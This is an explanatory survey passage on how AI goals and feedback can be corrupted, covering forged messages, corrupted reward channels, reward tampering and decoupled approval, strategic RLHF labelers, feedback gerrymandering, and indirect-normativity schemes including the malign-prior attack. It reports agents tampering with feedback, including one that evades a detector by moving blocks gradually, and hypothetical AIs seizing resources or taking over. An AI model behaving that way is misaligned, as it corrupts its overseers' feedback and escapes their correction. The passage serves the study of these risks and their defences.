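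More messages can even lower the odds. They are 6.6 to 1 after one message and 8.9 to 1 after two, but they fall with the third. An honest channel with a 5% error rate would produce an occasional "B", so a long run of "A"s begins to look like the attacker's work, and after fifty the odds are down to 1.7 to 1. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of line-ups, the police make a mistake that leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%.

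A careful forger would include a few "B"s to imitate honest errors. If the agent expects forgeries to imitate these errors perfectly, the odds for A level off just below 1/f, or 10 to 1.

The same three forged messages therefore leave one agent almost certain of A and another about 90% sure. How far the attacker can move an agent's beliefs depends on the agent's model of what produces its evidence. In Dewey's design, that model is part of the rule P(U | h). The agent must either take f from its designers or estimate it from experience.

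### Learning whom to trust

The safest way to estimate a source's reliability is to compare its reports with the truth once the truth is known. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose result can be checked later. No similar check settles what a person wants, because the later evidence is usually more testimony. The alternative is to judge a source by how well its reports fit what one already believes. For example, someone who hears a stranger say that the Earth is flat will mostly conclude that the stranger is unreliable.

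The paper studies Erik Olsson's model of this second method. The agent keeps a probability for the hypothesis and a separate estimate of the source's reliability, and it updates both after every report. Suppose B is the right goal but the agent is 90% sure of A, and its estimate of the source's reliability averages 2/3, the starting value that von Sydow and colleagues used. The source sends "B" three times.

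- After the first "B", the agent's belief in A falls to 82% and its estimate of the source's reliability falls to 0.55.
- After the second, they fall to 79% and 0.47. The agent now takes the source to be wrong more often than right.
- The third "B" therefore counts as evidence for A, and the agent's belief in A rises to 81%.

The genuine correction has reinforced the mistake, partly because the agent updates its two estimates separately. If it instead tracked every combination of goal and reliability, its confidence in the mistaken goal would fall from 82% to 75% and then to 69%, and enough further "B"s would correct the mistake.

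In simulations of isolated agents with a fairly reliable source, agents that updated their trust in Olsson's way ended up with slightly less accurate beliefs than agents with fixed trust. In networks of 50 communicating agents, updating trust sped up progress at first but also led to more runs in which groups settled permanently on opposite answers. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a similar trap, in which repeated updating can leave learners who rely on testimony finding credible only those views of their sources that support the evidence they already accept.

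An agent can also be too suspicious from the start. If it thinks an attacker controls the channel with probability f = 0.9, and has no idea which goal the attacker favours, a genuine "B" raises its confidence in B from 50% to only 54.5%. If f is 1, no message changes its mind, so it can be neither deceived nor corrected and will pursue whatever goal its prior favoured. But if the agent is sure the attacker always sends "A", it can take any "B" as honest and give it the full 19 to 1 weight, for any f below 1.

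### Corrupted reward channels

Before the work on reward tampering, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the problem for agents that learn from rewards. Their agent moves between states, and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function produces from the true one:

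observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

where C_s may differ from state to state. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. There, C_s turns every true reward into 1. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs any world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and any reward it gains in one it misses in the other.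 The robot might suspect that the shower's high reward is false and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

Some assumption about the corruption is therefore necessary, but a limit on the number of corrupt states isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues assumed that at most *q* states are corrupt, that good states are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. In the worst case, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one, as a value learner should, still does almost as badly as possible. Each state provides evidence only about itself, so the agent never learns that a corrupt state's high reward is false, and it may stay there permanently.

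The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, which the paper calls decoupled feedback. For example, the robot could leave the bathroom and ask someone in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives the report "the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1". The report must be true, because it could only be false if both states were corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only each state's report about itself. If these reports are 0 and 1, it can rule out just one of the four possible combinations of rewards. If at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known not to be corrupt, or from more than 2q states, so that most of the reports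 are correct.

This works for faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a broken sensor. It doesn't help if a person is wrong about showers, because they will be wrong in every room, or if Tom has Anna's phone, because he can answer from it wherever the assistant is. The paper also shows that an agent in an assistance game can go wrong if all its evidence about a state comes from inside that state. In its example, the agent misreads the human's actions in a corrupt state, concludes that the human likes being there, and never leaves.

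When outside evidence is unavailable, an agent can reduce the damage by "quantilising", which means picking at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is as easy as before, its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for an agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward.

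### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a training method. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. The supervisor considers the long-term consequences of the action being rated, and the agent adjusts its policy using only that rating.

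Suppose the action the agent carries out interferes with the feedback and adds 100 to the rating. The extra 100 goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. Over many steps, every possible query receives the same average bonus, so the bonus doesn't favour any of them. In symbols, if δ(k) is the supervisor's true rating of the queried action *k* and *c* is the amount that tampering adds, the average update is

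E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make *k* more likely. The term with *c* vanishes because *c* is independent of *k* and these directions average to zero over the policy's own choices.

In the experiments, an agent collects apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks encodes its feedback score, and the agent can push the blocks.

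| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from doing so. But most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval itself. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to seek chances to tamper, though it will take those it meets. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

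The proof works only if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this condition too strong for many real settings, since some actions may raise their own ratings in particular. Tom's message that Anna would love a pizza, for example, raises the rating of pizza and of nothing else. The method also needs accurate approval. In the experiments, a network already trained on the true rewards provided it, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

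### People who misreport on purpose

In the cases so far, every message that really came from the right person was honest. When a system serves several people, they may have reason to lie. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots to follow human preferences, people compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns to produce what they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when these people, called labelers, answer strategically. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

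One of their examples fits Anna and Tom's household. Anna cares only about how healthy dinner is, and Tom only about how filling it is. A stew scores 1/2 on both, and a salad scores 3/4 for health and 0 for filling. If both people are honest, the stew wins with a total of 1 against 3/4. If Anna falsely claims to dislike filling food as much as she likes healthy food, her reported value for the stew is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The stew's total falls to 1/2, and the salad wins with 3/4. Anna's lie raises her true score from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers Tom's from 1/2 to 0.

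The paper shows that two existing RLHF methods for people with different preferences are vulnerable to this kind of lie. With one of them, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeler, cares about.

A training method that prevents this completely is called strategyproof. With *k* labelers, every strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. For ten labelers that is a tenth, and collecting more data doesn't help. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options. Following one voter works terribly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, as does choosing between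 two options when both are bad.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then give up perfect strategyproofness. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature and takes the median for each feature. If five people rate a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last person claims 1,000 instead, while the average jumps from 4 to 202. The method then chooses the policy with the best worst case, given how uncertain the estimates are. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeler, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The loss of welfare also shrinks to zero as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, provided each labeler makes enough comparisons.

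These guarantees require that the labelers' examples cover the range of possible policies and that each feature can vary without affecting the others. The household's menu fails the second condition, since Anna and Tom can't have a dinner as healthy as the salad and as filling as the stew.

Later work looks for strategyproof rules that lose less. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat a system's behaviour as a long list of two-way choices that people vote on separately. Exaggeration is useless because a vote has no strength, and with only two options nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. A "random dictatorship", which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would, is also strategyproof. Its worst-case loss of welfare has no limit, because a majority with a mild preference can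 override a minority that cares strongly. The loss was limited in all four of the paper's datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, approaches such a vote when people answer consistently and the training questions match those the system faces in use. That result depends on these conditions, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work in which pooled training gave annotators a reason to misreport.

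Other designs reward honesty directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes, such as "Bayesian truth serum", that draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related idea to language models and scores each participant by how much its answer helps predict the others' answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying alone, but this does not protect against a group that agrees on its lies beforehand. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for a rule under which truthful workers gain more influence or pay over time than those who misreport. Payments can work only if people value them more than control over the system, which becomes harder to arrange as the system becomes more powerful.

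### Honest answers from chosen people

Whoever decides which people answer which questions can steer the result, even when everyone tells the truth. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two people who can each judge one chatbot response. Alice tends to find health advice unsafe, and Bob tends to find political content unsafe. If Alice judges the health response and Bob the political one, both responses will probably be labelled unsafe. If they swap, both will probably pass. Each person does the same amount of work either way.

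Researchers tested this on existing collections of human judgments. They predicted each person's answers from past ones, then chose who would judge which items so as to push a model's scores up or down, while keeping everyone's workload and the number of judges per item the same. The size of the effect varied greatly. In one chatbot-safety set-up, the steered model flagged 63 percentage points more new responses as unsafe than models trained on neutral assignments. In three others, the difference was between 5 and 9 points, and one of those differences could have been chance. With ratings of hazards in road videos, steering moved the average score about 3.5 points in either direction on a 100-point scale. Fixing some of the video assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored people's past judgments, narrowed the gap between the models steered up and those steered down.

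The analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues helps explain why this works. Under pooled RLHF, a person's weight on a question is their share of the labels for it, so whoever assigns the questions also determines how much weight each person gets.

### What each defence assumes

The example of three "A" messages gives a rough way to compare defences. Each row changes one assumption about the attacker.

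| Defence | Assumption | Odds for A | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One attacker controls all three messages with probability 0.1 | 8.7 to 1 | |
| Independent sources | An attacker controls each message separately, with probability 0.1 | About 286 to 1 | One person behind all the sources |
| Authentication | The chance that one attacker controls all three falls to 0.001 | About 760 to 1 | A stolen key, or an owner who lies |
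| Evidence that is costly to fake | An attacker in control can fake all three only one time in five | About 39 to 1 | An attacker with enough to gain |
| Robust aggregation | At most one of the three is forged | At least 361 to 1 | More forgeries than the limit allows |

The odds reflect the numbers chosen for each row, so they don't rank the defences. They do show how much depends on each assumption.

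Independence is a demanding condition. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* counts a source as independent only if its report depends on the item it is about, and not on other items or other sources' reports. Three messages from one phone aren't independent, and neither are reports from three friends who all heard the same rumour. Authentication, such as a digital signature, shows whose key signed a message. It would stop Tom from typing on Anna's phone if he couldn't unlock it, but it wouldn't stop Anna from lying about the stew, or stop someone from choosing which questions she answers.

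Making deception harder deters only attackers for whom the gain isn't worth the extra effort. Requiring Anna to confirm her order in person is probably enough to protect a dinner. Attackers would go to far more trouble to deceive an AI that managed a country's budget, so the same requirement would protect it less. Honest people must make the extra effort too, so they will send fewer corrections.

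Robust aggregation needs a limit on how much of the evidence is false. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each honest label and can reverse it, but only up to a fixed number of times, and the learner is given an upper bound on that number. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) allows an attacker to change a fraction ε of the data in any way, and provides a guarantee that weakens in proportion to √ε. Both methods assume the limit. It can't be inferred from the data alone because a world with little corruption and a world with a lot can produce exactly the same observations, which is also the reason behind the no-free-lunch theorem.

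## How does indirect normativity keep interference out?

Each defence against forged messages fails if the forger is capable enough. Indirect normativity tries to make forgery less worthwhile. It defines the AI's goal in terms of the conclusions people would reach after an idealised process of reflection, so what they say today is only a clue to those conclusions. If Tom tricks the assistant into thinking that Anna wants pizza, he spoils one clue but doesn't change what Anna would conclude if she knew all the facts and had years to think.

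In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for indirect normativity because people's present values probably contain serious mistakes. Moral opinion has changed greatly over the centuries, and philosophers still disagree about the fundamentals. Anyone who wrote today's best moral theory into a very powerful AI might make that theory's mistakes permanent. Such an AI would also be better than its makers at working out what they would think after long reflection, so Bostrom proposes leaving that task to it. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts this with direct specification, in which the designers write down the values themselves.

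### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI would work out what Fred would want by combining a complete readout of his brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, with what it knew about the world. Yudkowsky calls the rule for doing this the "dynamic" and leaves its details open.

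The people in the extrapolation know more, think faster, and are closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder isn't part of Fred's volition.

These corrections would undo some manipulation. If Anna knew more, she would know that Tom had typed the message on her phone. But the craving for pizza that he talked her into might remain, depending on whether she would, on reflection, want such an afternoon to have shaped her tastes.

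Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act where many people's volitions agreed strongly, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. If the extrapolation was too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut down. In a late addition to the essay, Yudkowsky made the rules about agreement something humanity might choose for itself instead of a starting requirement, because they could make a bad starting rule too hard to replace.

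The scheme is only a starting point, and its first task is to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might not be an AI at all. Yudkowsky prefers this to a list of moral principles because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a list of ten principles would leave out the rest and offer no way to recover if one of the ten were wrong. He also wants to give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. He imagines religious terrorists writing one and asks what advice he would want them to follow. Neither side would follow advice to adopt the other's values, but both might accept a rule that extrapolates everyone's wishes.

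The programmers keep some influence, since different starting rules may lead to different final ones. Yudkowsky therefore considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He worries that this would let the past veto the future. An American of 1800 shown the year 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage. A Last Judge would also be a living person, whom somebody could deceive or bribe.

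Yudkowsky left one problem about interference unsolved. The AI is supposed to extrapolate how humanity will develop, but its own actions will be among the main influences on that development, so its extrapolation and its actions depend on each other. He called this the order-of-evaluation problem and was still looking for a way to stop the recursion.

### Christiano's formal definition

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) avoids the recursion by placing all the reflection inside a calculation that nothing in the outside world can affect. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The formalization has four steps.

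1. Researchers record a large amount of data about one person's brain, for example by neuroimaging. The definition picks out the simplest program that accounts for the data, and this program serves as a model of the person.
2. The definition puts the model in a simulated setting with access to a computer of unlimited speed and memory. Nobody has to build that computer. A mathematical description is enough, such as that of a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
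3. The simulated person thinks for as long as they like and then settles how the calculation should end. The calculation returns a single number, the utility.
4. The AI in the real world acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

An AI can raise a number that comes out of a sealed calculation because the simulated person may define the number in terms of what the AI does. With unlimited computing power, the person could, for instance, simulate the real world, including the AI, and score the result.

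Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page from Christiano's blog on AI control, puts the core of the idea in one line. For a possible world *w*,

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The same page proposes scoring actions instead of worlds. Designers then don't have to decide in advance how an AI should reason about the consequences of its actions, because the reflection can settle that too. But the imagined judge must be able to understand the consequences of an action at least as well as the AI does.

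Suppose the researchers scan Anna's brain on Monday and write the data into the assistant's goal. On Tuesday Tom forges a message, talks her into wanting pizza and puts the account in his own name. The goal doesn't change, because Monday's data stay the same and the simulated Anna never hears from Tom. The assistant can't change the goal by manipulating the living Anna either. If it drugged her until she approved of everything, her approval wouldn't affect the goal, and the simulated Anna would presumably give a world containing such an AI a very low score. The assistant meets Armstrong and colleagues' test for being uninfluenceable, because it has to learn a mathematical fact that was settled before anyone switched it on.

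The protection starts only when the scan is complete. Tom could have manipulated Anna on Sunday, or given the researchers a scan of his own brain. He can still mislead the AI about what the calculation would return, to the extent that the AI relies on living people to find out.

### Acting on a goal that nobody can compute

The AI could never run the calculation, so it has to guess the result. Christiano thought this would often be easy. People who read the definition can tell that torturing humans would almost certainly score badly, and an AI that reasons as well as they do can too. An AI that couldn't tell might still notice that people are good at predicting one another, and watch or ask them.

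A commenter on the proposal showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short string from which nobody can in practice recover the original, and add an instruction to search all possible data for a match. The definition still picks out the same person and the same utility, and people who know its history can still say that torture would score badly. But an AI with only the formula would know nothing about the person. Plain brain data are less opaque than a hash, but an AI with modest computing power might still be unable to get a usable model of a human from them. Asking people would not obviously help, because the AI would first need to know which questions were relevant to the formula.

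Other readers worried about what the AI would do before it worked out what its goal requires. Computers and raw materials will probably help whatever the goal turns out to be, so the AI might wreck the world to get them before learning that this was a mistake. The commenter who raised the hash replied that an AI able to see why it should take over the world could probably also see why it should do so without destroying anything. He worried instead that, with realistic computing power, the AI would not manage to do anything.

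### Can the AI influence a person who never hears from it?

The simulated person receives no messages from the AI but could use the unlimited computer to predict its behaviour. Their decision would then depend on what the AI would do, and the AI could choose its behaviour with that in mind. For example, it might resolve to cooperate only if the utility turned out to be easy to maximise, and a simulated person who foresaw this might choose such a utility. Decision theorists call this influence "acausal" because it works through each side's predictions of the other, without any signal between them. The causal diagrams used to test for influence have no arrow for it.

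The reply in the original discussion was that the calculation should take no input and publish its result blindly. If the people inside don't model the AI, its choices can't sway them. Simulating the AI would be dangerous in the same way as simulating any other hostile AI, and they would have to avoid both.

Christiano, however, wanted the simulated people to have that option. If they could watch the AI reasoning about them, they could reward exactly the behaviour they wanted, and could even get it to replace itself with a different kind of agent. The mathematics keeps messages out, but the simulated people decide when it is safe to look, so the isolation depends partly on their judgement. Another commenter described the arrangement as a trade between the AI, which controls our world but cares only about the calculation, and the simulated people, who care about our world but control only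 the calculation's result. The outcome of such a trade for our world depends on which side bargains better.

### Values that change during reflection

Even if nobody interferes, a person's wants may change during the reflection. One reader of Christiano's proposal imagined spending a lifetime in a box to decide whether to cure a man of cancer, and thought that resentment or mental illness might lead someone to give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that someone with unlimited computing power would first make a pleasant place to live and find some company, perhaps by simulating other people. But he expected to change in other ways. For instance, he would soon realise that he was in a hypothetical situation, which would shift his views about how much hypothetical people matter.

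Readers suggested other ways the proposal could fail. The simulated person might create an attractive companion and put off the work indefinitely. Small early choices about the surroundings might have large effects on the final answer. The person might also decide that selfishness is correct and direct the AI to serve the people in the simulation instead of those outside it.

More knowledge can itself change what people care about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, would eventually die out. The hunter-gatherer would not understand the scientist's wish. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggested that people's moral views also depend heavily on the status games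 around them, and that some of these games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. A simulated community would have its own status games.

Yudkowsky would give humanity's very distant future selves more power to forbid actions than to require them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would put enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Christiano's definition has no such limit unless the simulated person adds one.

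The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt in *On the limits of idealized values*. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and there may be no fact about which of them is right. If so, nobody can say that a simulated Anna has drifted from her true values, only that another procedure would have led her to different ones. People can still consult their imagined wiser selves as advisers, but they have to decide for themselves whose advice to take. Whoever chooses how long the simulated person reflects, with whom and in what surroundings then has real power over the result, even if they never alter the person's brain data.

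### Threats from distant agents

In 2013 a member of the online forum LessWrong announced a new argument against Christiano's approach and reported that Christiano agreed it was serious. The member left the argument out of the post because it drew on a subject the forum had banned, so readers had to ask for the details privately.

In his public reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take complete control of an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. The AI would need a "no-blackmail equilibrium", a stable way of behaving under which nobody gains by threatening it, and nobody knew how to describe one. He thought the danger applied to any AI, with or without indirect normativity, whose decisions take account of how other agents reason about it. He thought it also applied to simpler designs if they met an agent that could make credible commitments. Researchers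 at his institute were working on the problem.

Another participant thought the simulated researchers inside the definition could cope, because they could see any danger that readers of the forum could see and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood how to do it safely. He worried more about the AI outside, which might lose a bargaining game and abandon its goal before it had worked out what the goal required. He also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between blackmail and ordinary hard bargaining.

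### Attacks through the universal prior

Christiano's definition relies on the simplest program that accounts for the brain data. The usual way to make "simplest" precise is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and gives each program a weight according to its length:

weight ∝ 2^(−length of the program in bits)

A program ten bits shorter than another gets 2¹⁰ (1,024) times its weight. Running time makes no difference to the weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) points out that this leads to an unintuitive notion of simplicity. To predict what a person will type, a program could simulate the Earth or the entire universe. The universe is probably "simpler" because its initial conditions are easier to describe than the Earth's, although the program then needs extra bits to find the person. The program could also simulate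 a completely different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours.

Christiano argued that this last possibility leaves room for an attack. Some short programs may generate universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants of such a universe might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions. They could then choose a part of their own universe that a short program would read as its output, and write there an exact copy of the data those people are trying to explain. After a certain point, they would write whatever suited them. Christiano (2011) had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that someone with far greater resources could simulate a formally specified person, alter that person's surroundings, and so control what the person appears to say. In Anna's case, the winning program would match her brain scan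 in every detail, then have her emerge from the simulated room with a utility function the simulators chose.

The outcome depends on which program is shorter. The honest program must describe our physics and then specify where in the universe the brain data are, which takes up most of its length. The simulators' program must also describe a universe and specify where to read the data, but the inhabitants of that universe can choose the location that is easiest to specify. They can also concentrate on the predictions that matter most, and their thinking doesn't lengthen the program. If their program were 990 bits long and the honest one 1,000, the simulators would get 1,024 times the weight.

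Critics replied that singling out important predictions might take many bits, and that an honest program could use the same shortcut. Christiano answered that the honest program would have to include the shortcut explicitly, in very few bits, while the simulators would find the best version themselves. He agreed that the argument depends entirely on these bit counts, and it includes no way to measure them.

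Another objection is that the prior may be right. Wyeth (2025) used to think that if sound reasoning gives a high probability to living in a simulation run by meddlers, people should believe it too, and there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he says he has partly changed his mind. Either way, his original objection is weaker for a goal than for a belief. If the simulators' program really has most of the weight, an AI that thinks so is correct, but a goal that refers to whichever program has the most weight now refers to the simulators' Anna. Nobody has deceived the AI, but the simulators have done what Tom does when he puts the account in his own name.

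A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the problem belongs to decision theory. The simulators have a reason to interfere only if it works, so an agent that firmly refuses to act on their predictions removes that reason. Another commenter asked how such an agent would learn about its situation, since it needs some prior before it can decide anything. The refusal also requires an agent that can choose. A definition that refers to the prior can't make choices, so whoever writes the definition would have to include the refusal in advance.

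The debate has extended beyond the universal prior. LessWrong's *Malign prior arguments* lists a 2024 post in which David Matolcsi treats the attack as a special case of a simpler argument, and a 2022 post in which Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but not that this is a big deal. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, which is somewhat reassuring to people who build predictors. It is less reassuring here, because a goal can refer to a quantity that nobody can calculate, and the AI will do its best to estimate it.

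### Goals that other AIs are meant to steer

Under Bostrom's Hail Mary plan, by contrast, an AI would listen to superintelligences elsewhere. Bostrom regards coherent extrapolated volition as the better goal, but thinks people may not learn to program it in time. In that case, an AI that followed the Hail Mary plan might do better than one with a botched goal, provided some of those superintelligences cared about beings like humans.

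Bostrom's preferred way to arrange this is a "porous" value. The AI would want AIs all over the universe to build some small object, which he calls a cookie, such as a particular one-megabyte file. A superintelligence could make a cookie with very few resources, but the AI on Earth can't make one in a distant region by itself. It would therefore offer other AIs some influence over its actions in exchange for cookies, through acausal trade. An advantage over copying what aliens build is that the AI on Earth knows about the people here, so a benevolent AI far away could make cookies in exchange for the Earth AI helping them.

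Bostrom combines the porous value with whatever main goal the designers have managed to specify. Let U₁ be the main goal and U₂ a number between 0 and 1 for how well the cookie wish is satisfied. When U₁ isn't negative,

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂) + εU₂

where γ sets the importance of cookies and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in them even if U₁ is 0. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the AI could score 100 on its main goal without trading. If a trade would raise U₂ from 0 to 0.5, the bracket rises from 1 to 1.05. The AI would then accept any fall in U₁ that left it above about 95.2, because 95.2 × 1.05 is roughly 100.

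U₂ is hard to define. If it is the fraction of all regions of space that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ has a superintelligence, no trade can change it noticeably. Bostrom therefore considers the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie. But that would again reward alien AIs for copying themselves, and rivals might together use up resources worth as much as the influence they were competing for. His filter for independent origin removes this incentive by excluding any AI that another superintelligence directly or indirectly created.

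Even with the filter, an AI could increase its share by preventing others from arising. Bostrom suggests also excluding any AI whose existence the AI on Earth could have affected, though this slightly raises the chance that nobody qualifies. He would also let only a limited number of the nearest AIs bid, because otherwise the influence each one gets would shrink until it was barely worth the resources needed to make a cookie. Finally, a cookie should count only if its maker built it to trade with this particular AI, so that the AI can't rely on cookies made to trade with others.

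Bostrom explains that making human DNA the recipe for the cookie would not restrict trade to AIs from human-like civilisations. In a small universe, nobody else has human DNA. A universe big enough to contain other civilisations with human DNA also contains young AIs whose goals call for cookies based on almost every other possible genome. An alien AI could build a cookie from any plausible DNA and find a young AI to trade with, so the recipe wouldn't select for human-like origins. The designers of a porous goal try to choose which outsiders get in instead of keeping them all out, but they can't program the filter they want, which is "friendly to humans".

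### Questions that come before the AI

Leake and Persson, at the research organisation Orthogonal, developed a form of indirect normativity that needs no brain scan, called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). Before anyone launches the AI, somebody stores a string of data, the "question", on a computer. People then spend some time on a reply and store that too. The AI's goal depends on what they would have replied if the stored question had been different, starting with something like "return a good scoring of actions". The reply is a piece of mathematics that scores every available action between 0 and 1, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

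The people can work on the problem over many intervals, because their reply can refer to the replies they would have given to further questions. They could pass their notes to another imagined version of themselves and ask it to continue. The reflection can therefore be very long in total, even though each interval is a stretch of ordinary life.

The definition has to find the stored question among all computable universes, which it does with pairs of small programs. The first program splits a state of the world into the stored string and everything else. The second replaces the stored string with a different one and rebuilds the world around it. Simpler pairs get more weight. Unlike the universal prior, this scheme also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

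The search can go wrong by accident, so that changing the string produces garbage. Someone can also mislead it deliberately, which the scheme's designers call adversarial mislocation. Aliens or the AI itself might plant fake questions and answers for the search to find. The AI could fill almost all the space it can reach with fakes that are easier to find than the original. To prevent this, the scheme requires that the question come before the answer and the answer before the first instance of the AI, so nothing the AI builds later can qualify.

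Leake and Persson's formal version adds further protections. The designers give the AI two large records of the world, one from before the question and one made after it but before the launch, which help identify where and when the question occurred. For each pair of programs, the search uses only the closest states in time that fit, which is meant to exclude copies that attackers make later. A valid answer also carries a signature, a long code calculated from the answer and the question together. This calculation is meant to take a lot of computation, so that the search programs can't produce an answer themselves. The search may still return several scoring functions, so the definition has to combine them. Averaging would work, but Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would reduce the advantage of threats between the functions.

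The rule about order guards against interference by the AI better than interference by aliens, because some aliens may have existed long before the AI, and simulators could reproduce the entire sequence of question, answer and launch. The interval also has to take place in the real world, where Tom can talk to the people in it. QACI prevents him from interfering only after they have stored their answer.

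### Judges in a protected future

Christiano later proposed another definition in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check it. He had come to doubt that an AI able to gain power could also reason about the abstract calculation in his 2012 definition. He was also uneasy about relying on hypothetical people whose lives were so unlike real ones.

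In the new definition, people today delegate the judgement to people in a possible future, who may delegate it in turn, until the last people in the chain say what they want to happen. All of them live in worlds where an AI protects them while they think. Ideally, they could not tell from their lives that they were part of a definition. To estimate their verdict, the AI has to predict how people behave and what the future will be like, and an AI that is good at gaining power should be able to do both.

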